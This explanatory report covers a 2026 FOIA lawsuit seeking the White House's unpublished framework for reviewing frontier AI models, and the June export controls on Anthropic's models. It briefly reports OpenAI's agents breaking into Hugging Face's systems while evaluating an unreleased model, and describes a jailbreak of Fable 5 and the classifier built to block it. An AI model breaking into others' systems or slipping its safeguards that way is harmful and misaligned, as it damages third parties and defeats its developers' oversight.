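# Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House's undisclosed rules for reviewing AI models before release

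## What is this lawsuit, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* is a lawsuit over records of how the US government reviews new AI models. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit in Washington, filed it on 1 September 2026 in the US District Court for the District of Columbia under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agencies' records. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Treasury. Protect Democracy wants the text of a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before their release, which the administration finished by 1 August but has not published. It also wants the names of the "trusted partners", the organisations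 cleared to use such a model early, and records showing the government's legal authority. On 30 October ONCD, answering for all four defendants, withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a news report that draws on ONCD's response letter, mentions no court ruling on that refusal, and no later step in the case was publicly known by early December 2026.

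The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The same order called for a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, through which the government and companies share and fix software vulnerabilities. The suit seeks records on that too. Although the records concern AI, the judge must apply records law to decide whether the agencies searched properly and whether they can withhold what they found.

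### The parties

Protect Democracy's founders include Ian Bassin and Justin Florence, both former lawyers in the Obama White House. Florence is one of the lawyers on this case. In the *Complaint* (2026) that opened the suit, Protect Democracy describes itself as non-partisan and says its mission is to keep American democracy from sliding toward authoritarian government. It is a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity and solicits donations on its website. Federal tax law does not require such charities to publish their donors' names.

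Protect Democracy openly criticizes the administration. On its page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. This criticism does not affect the group's right to the records, because under FOIA, requesters have to explain why they want records only when they seek priority or a fee waiver.

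A requester who seeks priority because of an urgent need to inform the public must be "primarily engaged in disseminating information". Protect Democracy cites two rulings from the same Washington court, in 2017 and 2020, to show that it qualifies. In the 2017 case, against the Defense Department, the group wanted to know what law the executive branch thought it was acting under, as it does in this lawsuit. That case concerned the April 2017 missile strike on a Syrian air base, and the judge ordered the government to speed up its processing of the request.

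The four defendants have quite different connections to AI policy.

- **ONCD** coordinates national cyber policy from within the Executive Office of the President. It is a newcomer to FOIA procedure: it proposed its own FOIA regulations only on 31 March 2026.
- **OSTP** coordinates science and technology policy, also from within the Executive Office. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is the president's science adviser.
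- **BIS** administers export controls. It used them on 12 June to issue a directive that led the AI developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide.
- **The Treasury** has a part under the order itself. WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm blog, lists the Treasury secretary with the secretaries of war and homeland security among the officials responsible for the section on frontier models, the models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

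Protect Democracy did not sue the National Security Agency (NSA), even though the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the framework. According to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others on that decision. The NSA's absence fits the complaint, which disclaims any interest in the classified tests and thresholds and asks for the unclassified procedure around them.

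### How a FOIA case runs

A FOIA case starts with a written request that describes the records well enough for an agency to look for them. Protect Democracy sent essentially the same request to all four bodies on 7 August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the records within 20 business days, the period FOIA gives an agency to decide whether it will comply. An agency may take ten more business days in unusual circumstances. In a 2013 case against the Federal Election Commission, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must say within the period which records it will release and which exemptions it will claim. The agency can release the records later, but must do so promptly.

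Agencies routinely miss these deadlines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. Simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

A requester with a compelling need can ask for expedited processing, which moves a request ahead of others, and the agency then has 10 calendar days to say yes or no. Even a yes sets no delivery date; the agency must process the request as soon as practicable. This shorter deadline got Protect Democracy into court so quickly. The ordinary 20 working days on the August requests ran until 4 September, so the group sued three working days before they were up. Its position was strongest on the refusal to hurry, and the four defendants stood differently even on that:

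- ONCD wrote on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated the letter as a denial of expedited processing and appealed to ONCD the next day.
- BIS and the Treasury did not answer within 10 days.
- OSTP replied on 17 August that the request had to arrive by another route. The group delivered it again on 25 August, which restarted the clock, so OSTP's 10 days had not run out when the suit began.

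A FOIA requester must normally appeal inside the agency before suing, but may go straight to court if the agency misses its deadline. The Washington district court can hear any FOIA case, wherever the requester lives. Protect Democracy filed its complaint together with *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a request for an order, before any final judgment, requiring the agencies to expedite their handling of the request. In the complaint, the group proposed that the agencies prove by 15 September that their search was adequate, and provide the non-exempt records and a list of everything withheld by 30 September.

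After that, much of a FOIA case happens between the lawyers, who negotiate a schedule and tell the judge about it in joint status reports. *Democracy Forward Foundation v. Office of Management and Budget* (O'Hara, Price and Martire, 2025) describes a September 2025 report from a similar suit against the White House budget office, which was still searching for some records while announcing that it would withhold others. A judge who loses patience can impose a schedule. In another case, a judge ordered agencies to process at least 1,000 pages a month and to report every 14 days (Democracy Docket, *Minute order*, 2026).

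Protect Democracy and the government filed their joint report on 15 September, in which the group cut its request from six categories of records to four. By then OSTP had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of their substance blacked out. The "all 30 records" in the October refusal are therefore all the records in that response, not all the records the government has produced in the case.

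An agency that withholds records in litigation usually supplies a Vaughn index, which describes each record and gives the exemption claimed for it. The index, named after the 1973 appeals court decision *Vaughn v. Rosen*, helps a requester challenge the withholding of documents it has never seen. ONCD's letter of 30 October came with an index covering 60 pages.

Most FOIA cases then end in summary judgment, a decision on written submissions without a trial. Officials submit sworn declarations explaining why each exemption applies, the requester challenges them, and the judge decides. If the declarations are too vague, the judge can demand better ones. The judge can also read the withheld records privately (*in camera* review). FOIA expressly allows this but does not require it, and judges often prefer to rely on the declarations, especially where national security is involved. The sixty pages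 at issue here could be read in an afternoon, so their volume is no obstacle to private review. The judge must also consider segregability, the duty to release any parts of a record that are not exempt. The losing side can appeal.

### The nine exemptions and the burden of proof

FOIA requires agencies to disclose records on request but lets them withhold nine categories of information. The government relied on four of those categories in its October letter, according to Bot Mutiny.

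| Exemption | What it covers | Claimed on 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national defence or foreign policy information | Yes |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | No |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects from disclosure | Yes |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information | Yes |
| 5 | Privileged communications within or between agencies, including legal advice and internal deliberation | Yes |
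| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly invade privacy | No |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, where release would cause one of several listed harms | No |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions | No |
| 9 | Geological and geophysical data about wells | No |

The government must justify each withholding. Protect Democracy does not have to prove that the framework is harmless or that the public needs it. The judge decides without presuming that the agency was right, although courts give considerable weight to officials' sworn predictions about national security. Since 2016, the statute has also barred an agency from withholding information unless it foresees that disclosure would cause actual harm to the interest an exemption protects, or another law forbids disclosure.

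The two sides can also disagree about when the government must meet its burden. In a suit against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the requester, US Right to Know, argued in the *Joint Status Report* (2026) that the agency should produce its evidence before the two sides wrote their briefs. Otherwise, a requester spends time and money contesting reasons it has not yet heard in full.

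### What the court can and cannot order

A judge in a FOIA case can order an agency to search again, process a request faster or release records it has improperly withheld, and can make the government pay a successful requester's legal fees. The judge can do little else. The two counts in Protect Democracy's complaint, on expedited processing and the failure to produce documents, both fall within these powers.

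This suit cannot strike down the framework, stop the government from reviewing a model, or add a company to the list of trusted partners. Someone who thinks the review itself is unlawful would have to bring a different case under a different statute. If the judge upholds every exemption, that would not show that the framework is lawful, because the court will have decided only that the government may withhold the records.

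FOIA also covers only records that an agency already has. It does not require officials to answer questions or write new explanations. If nobody in the administration wrote down the legal basis for the framework, even a complete victory would not produce a record of it, though learning that none exists would be informative. FOIA does not apply to private firms, so Protect Democracy cannot use it to get copies of the framework from AI companies.

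The exemptions mostly allow secrecy rather than require it. The White House could publish the text at any time, whatever happens in court, unless classification or another law prohibits it.

### Timeline

Dates up to 1 September 2026 come from the complaint unless another source appears.

- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **12 June:** BIS issues the directive that leads Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide.
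- **30 June:** BIS lifts its export controls on both models.
- **14 July:** The White House announces GOLD EAGLE.
- **31 July:** The date on the seven-page framework document, according to the index that Bot Mutiny describes.
- **3 August:** News that the framework is finished but unpublished appears in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Five Democratic senators write to the administration the same day asking for a public one, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.
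- **7 August:** Protect Democracy files its four FOIA requests.
- **17 August:** ONCD replies that it will need more than 20 days.
- **1 September:** Protect Democracy sues and asks for a preliminary injunction.
- **September:** Groups as far apart as Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute call for publication in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).
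- **15 September:** The parties file their joint status report with the narrowed request.
- **30 October:** ONCD withholds all 30 records, despite an agreement that the two sides had struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

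## What is known about the review rules?

The White House has published the order that called for the framework but not the framework itself, so Section 3 of the order is the only official text available on how the review should work. Almost everything else known about the finished rules comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The rest comes from a few remarks by unnamed White House officials and from the descriptions the government has had to give of the records it is withholding from Protect Democracy.

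### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the order gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, lists them as the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They had to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. Section 3 gives BIS no role by name, though BIS is a defendant in the lawsuit.

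Section 3(a) requires these officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. This one covers only cybersecurity, so on a plain reading, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

Section 3(a) also requires the NSA's director to set a threshold above which a model counts. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA's director does not even have to consult NIST's director about the threshold. It is less clear who applies the threshold to a particular model. The NSA's director may well do that too, but the order only lets developers ask "the Federal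 Government" whether a model counts.

Nothing in section 3(a) requires a developer's consent, so the NSA could run its tests on any model already on the market. For an unreleased model it needs the developer's cooperation, which is the subject of section 3(b). That part of the order calls for a voluntary framework, designed "with AI developers", through which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
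- give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get the model early.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long they can have it before everyone else does, so a developer that gives the government the full 30 days could wait much longer before selling the model to the public. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) instead describes the period as one before public release, and other news reports do much the same.

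Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) also goes slightly beyond the text of section 3(b) by describing the government's access as "exclusive". The section does not use that word or require the developer's own staff to stop using the model while officials examine it.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or leak the model). The order leaves the content of these requirements to the framework. It also says little about trusted partners, whose early access is meant to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Section 2(c) gives some idea of who might qualify. It directs the homeland security secretary to help state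 and local authorities and organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The 30-day review period evolved from a May draft that allowed 90 days, which Trump declined to sign, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reports that the 90-day review would have been mandatory.

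Section 3(c) rules out that stronger version by barring anyone from reading section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This restriction has less effect than it seems to. A writer for the legal website Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system in this order anyway, because he cited no statute that would support one. Section 3(c) also limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. BIS used one such power, over exports, to issue its directive to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced into the review could not sue simply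 because officials had ignored section 3(c).

### What the order classifies

Section 3 of the order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process. The wording is ambiguous about whether the threshold is classified too. If the benchmarking process is meant both to assess models and to determine the threshold, the threshold is presumably classified. If setting the threshold is a separate duty, the order doesn't specify whether the threshold is classified. Axios reported that it was, as did *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Protect Democracy's lawyers take the narrower view that the order classifies only the benchmarking method.

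The order allows the officials to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to. A company could therefore learn how its model scored without seeing the tests.

Section 3(b) does not classify the framework itself, and the order, which is public, sets out the framework's main elements. But as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes, the order does not require the White House to publish the finished text. The order also does not prevent officials from classifying that text later under the government's general secrecy rules. They might have a reason to classify at least part of it if, for example, it revealed the threshold.

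The administration's first public comment suggested that the framework was unclassified. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The official defended keeping it private by saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy cites this remark as evidence that the framework is unclassified. It is the best public evidence for that, but the official spoke of "things" in general and did not say outright that the framework was one of them. By 30 October, ONCD was claiming the FOIA exemption for classified information.

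### The August briefing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the rules. The official who spoke to Axios on 3 August said the administration was also dealing with "many more" companies. On 4 August, White House staff went over the completed framework with invited firms.

No official list of attendees is public. Forlini's anonymous sources named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with various smaller companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, adds Google, but one of her sources described only a handful of companies in the room when officials discussed the framework. The Next Web, relying on Semafor's reporting, wrote that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. These accounts may be compatible, because Axios referred to more than one meeting and different companies may have attended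 different ones. They agree that the largest American developers were there.

According to Nolan, the companies that attended agreed to the proposed arrangement, but she does not report what any of them promised to do. Because the framework is voluntary, agreeing could mean anything from committing to submit their next model to simply not objecting.

The companies did not get to keep a copy. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites anonymous sources saying that attendees could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory. This makes the leaks harder to judge, because someone recalling a seven-page document after one meeting can easily report its main points correctly but get a qualification wrong, and legal rules often depend on their qualifications.

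It was also somewhat unclear whether the text was final. Forlini called it the "current draft" and reported that attendees had suggested another event on the proposal. The White House official's statement on 3 August and the date of 31 July on the copy that the government later found both suggest that it was final. Most likely, the text was finished but much of the detail needed to apply it was not.

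Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting, who said officials told the companies that the framework would stay private but that the White House would hold a public event later in August to promote it. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about the event or the reasons for secrecy. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

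### What the finished framework reportedly contains

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, is the fullest account of the rules and is based on multiple people briefed on what happened there. Two other news organisations had their own sources. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) draws on three people familiar with the policy, and Nolan had a source familiar with the briefing. Protect Democracy's memorandum bases its summary on the Axios reports, so it is not further confirmation.

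The table compares these accounts with the order. The middle column contains only official text, and the right-hand column comes entirely from anonymous sources. No named person in this reporting has described the finished framework's contents.

| Subject | The order (official text) | The finished framework (anonymous sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a threshold based on advanced cyber capabilities | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (Axios); neither term clearly defined (Axios, Nolan) |
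| Open models | Not mentioned | Outside the framework (Axios, Dahlkamp and colleagues) |
| When the government gets a model | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During a 30-day review before release, in a form close to the public version (Axios) |
| Security during the review | "Appropriate" requirements, to be set later | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model (Axios) |
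| Employees' access | No specific rule | Limited during the review (Axios) |
| Who conducts the review | "The Federal Government" | Officials from several parts of the administration (Axios) |
| Trusted partners | Chosen by developers and government together | Identities unknown; unclear whether foreign governments qualify (Axios) |

The claim that the framework excludes open models has the strongest support, because Axios and POLITICO each reported it from their own sources. An open model, often called open-weight, is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and a person who has them can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Axios' sources also said the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released.

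Excluding open-weight models also leaves out the strongest Chinese models, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. POLITICO noted that open models did not yet match the best American systems. That could justify excluding them for now, though a capability threshold would exclude weaker models without a separate rule. If an open model reached the threshold, a review before release would be especially useful, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Campus Technology observed that the distinction between open and closed models would become harder to defend as open models catch up.

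Open-weight developers may also dislike being excluded from review. According to Nolan, companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them.

The reported definition of a covered frontier model does not fit the order well. Trump asked for a threshold that officials could measure with tests. Axios' sources and Nolan's source described a general formula that does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework may give the formula while the classified benchmark sets the precise limit. If so, a company that has not seen the benchmark would have to ask the government whether its model qualified. The formula is also broader than the order, since a model can pose a national security risk unrelated to hacking. Campus Technology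 describes the framework as applying to closed models with state-of-the-art *cybersecurity* capabilities, which would fit the order better. There is no way to tell which version is right without the framework's text.

The limit on employees' access matters most to developers, but the evidence for it is thin. Axios wrote only that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan thought this seemed to mean the developer's own staff, and Protect Democracy's lawyers read it the same way. If they are right, a company would have to restrict internal use of its best model for up to a month. Many developers use unreleased models to write code and do research. But the limit may apply only to the copy under review. The order calls for safeguards against insider risk while the government has the model, and restricting who may handle that copy would be an ordinary safeguard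 that hardly affects the company's other copies.

Which reading is correct matters for safety as well as for business. Companies often use a model internally for some time before they sell it, and Nolan notes that critics of earlier governance proposals saw this internal use as a blind spot. Restricting internal use would at least address the problem, though late. Axios' sources said that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but by then the company may have been using the model for months.

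### Leaks and official descriptions since September

In the next substantial leak, on 9 September, anonymous sources told Axios that the final copy of the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. Such an incident was then in the news. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model in early May.

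The omission shows how narrow the review is, but it does not breach the order, which never mentions incident reports. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, though not to the public.

Axios' sources also said three basic questions were still unanswered more than a month after the briefing: how a company should approach the government, who would review or have access to the models, and what a covered frontier model was. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The sources are in or near an industry that wants clear rules, and may be exaggerating out of frustration. But their account agrees with the August reports, and two of the three questions concern matters that officials were supposed to settle by 1 August under section 3. A White House official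 responded that the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders on the implementation of the framework".

The lawsuit has produced a little official information. Marcus could learn little more from OSTP's heavily redacted pages than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Bot Mutiny reports that ONCD's index of withheld records lists emails in which the government told AI developers which trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government drew those names from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received. The emails start on 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework's deadline. Officials were evidently clearing early users before the rules for doing so were complete, and the framework may have formalized an existing practice.

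The main questions still open in October were which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question affects allies that do their own testing, such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI in July. When Axios asked in August about early access for foreign governments, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators had asked the administration how far industry had influenced the text.

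### One model's path through the review

To see how much guidance these rules would give a developer, suppose an American company is finishing Heron, a closed-source model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company wants to cooperate with the government.

The company first asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The order lets it ask while the model is still under development but does not name an office to contact. ONCD handles the customer lists, so the company might try there. The company cannot run the classified tests itself unless the government shares them, so it has to wait for an answer. Section 3 sets no deadline for that answer and provides no appeal. If the answer is no, the company can release Heron without any further step under section 3. It can also do so if it never asks, since taking part is voluntary.

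Suppose the answer is yes, and the company hands over a nearly finished Heron on 1 March. The government can keep its access until 31 March at the latest. If the anonymous accounts are correct, Heron is kept in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who uses the model. It is unclear from the accounts whether that environment belongs to the government or the company. It is also not known what happens if the company improves Heron in mid-March. Officials might test the new version in the time remaining, or they might want to start again.

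Reviewers come from several parts of the administration, but it is not clear who makes the final decision. Campus Technology reported that after the August meeting, officials were still developing testing standards and deciding what NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would do. The order describes a test for whether a model is covered, but not one that a covered model has to pass.

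That gap would matter most if the reviewers found something alarming, such as an ability to break into the control systems of power plants. They could ask the company to add safeguards or delay the release, but Section 3 gives them no power to require either. The company could refuse, though a sensible one would consider the possibility of being treated like Anthropic, against which BIS used export controls in June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls that episode an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

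By 31 March, Heron is ready for its trusted partners. The company has given ONCD a list of customers and receives an email naming those the government has cleared. This step is better supported than most because it comes from the government's own description of its records. The criteria for clearance are unknown, so if the company had proposed a hospital group, a bank and a British government laboratory, it could not have predicted which of them officials would accept. It is also unclear whether the company could give Heron to a customer that officials had rejected. The order does not forbid it, but the framework might make clearance a condition of taking part.

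Neither the order nor any report on the framework specifies how long the trusted partners then have Heron to themselves, or whether the company needs another answer from the government before it sells the model to everyone. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request and launched generally on 9 July, 13 days later. Both dates fall before the framework was finished, so they are a weak guide to what would happen to Heron. The company could put Heron on general sale on 1 April or wait until the summer without breaking any published rule.

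## How has the government limited model releases in practice?

In June 2026, before the framework was finished, the government limited the release of three models from two American developers, through export controls on Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

| Model | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Required a licence for any foreign user | Offline for everyone from 12 June to 1 July |
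| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Imposed the same requirement, then eased it on 26 June | Offline for everyone for two weeks, then back for selected US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Asked the company to limit the launch | Open to a small group from 26 June and to everyone from 9 July |

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 is a weaker version of Mythos 5, the company's strongest cybersecurity model, and has extra safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing.

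The government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The government had also approved the launch, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That anonymous person is the only source for the approval. The framework meant to organise such reviews was still seven weeks away.

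At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

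Protect Democracy says that BIS gave Anthropic a ninety-minute deadline. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites a customer's lawsuit and an article on the legal website Lawfare for its account of the directive. Anthropic's statement that day included the time the letter arrived but mentioned no deadline.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. Anthropic described this as the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed online. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still testing the two models.

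### The government's reasons

In the letter, Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Officials separately told Anthropic that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards. The two reasons are connected, because a hostile user who got around the safeguards could use the model's hacking abilities. They do not explain why the restriction also had to cover people such as Canadian programmers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

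Most of what is known about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. On 12 June the company said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. By 30 June the company's account was somewhat less reassuring. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report Anthropic as saying that Amazon researchers had discovered the method, and that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

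More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic. In an open letter sent on 14 June, they asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, who heads ONCD, to lift the restrictions.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the directive at a House hearing in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

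That answer is awkward for the government if Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* reports Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought well of the safeguards overall while other officials worried about one gap. But the government's case for an emergency shutdown would be easier to believe if it had published the evaluation Kessler mentioned.

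Kessler also confirmed the directive had not gone through an interagency review. BIS had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He said these letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licensing decisions involve. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

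Some critics suspect that the June directive was meant to punish Anthropic further. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply-chain risk". The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. Two weeks after the directive, officials also restricted OpenAI, whose relations with the administration were less strained, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. It might still help explain why OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a threat of prosecution.

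### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. He cited "significant progress" and said "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

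The annex is not public. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Protect Democracy complains that neither their names nor the selection criteria have been published. Trump's order also uses the phrase "trusted partners", but as part of its voluntary framework, whereas Lutnick used it to define who was exempt from a mandatory control.

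Mythos 5 came back first even though it was the stronger model. It was going to a list of known organisations, while Fable 5 was for anyone with an account. Fable 5 also depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

To fix that problem, Anthropic trained a better classifier, a program that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admitted that some users would find this frustrating. It also warned that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was "probably impossible".

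Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick announced on X on 30 June that BIS had withdrawn the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both models became available again the next day, though Mythos 5 was still limited to selected organisations.

The withdrawal of the licence requirement came with commitments from Anthropic. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic also said it was giving designated government partners expanded early access to Mythos and Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week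 government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

The government still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was working with officials to extend access to its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. It no longer needed an export licence to do that, but it evidently did not want to proceed without the officials.

### OpenAI's limited release

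OpenAI announced its own restriction on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. It had shown the government what its new models could do, and the government had asked it to release them to a small group of users first. In a passage Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI described these users as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards a wider release while it worked with the administration on the framework and a "repeatable process for future model releases".

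OpenAI itself announced the request and its compliance, so both are well documented. It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI's wording shows only that the government knew who they were, whereas Thomas and colleagues call them "vetted" and Protect Democracy calls them "government-vetted". The emails in which officials told developers which partners they had cleared begin on 25 June, one day before the announcement. This timing supports the claim that the government vetted the partners, although the first emails could equally have been about Mythos 5.

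Protect Democracy goes further and alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government. It makes the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for a claim that the plaintiff thinks is true but cannot yet prove. Such an agreement is possible, but a phone request that OpenAI chose to follow would have produced the same result.

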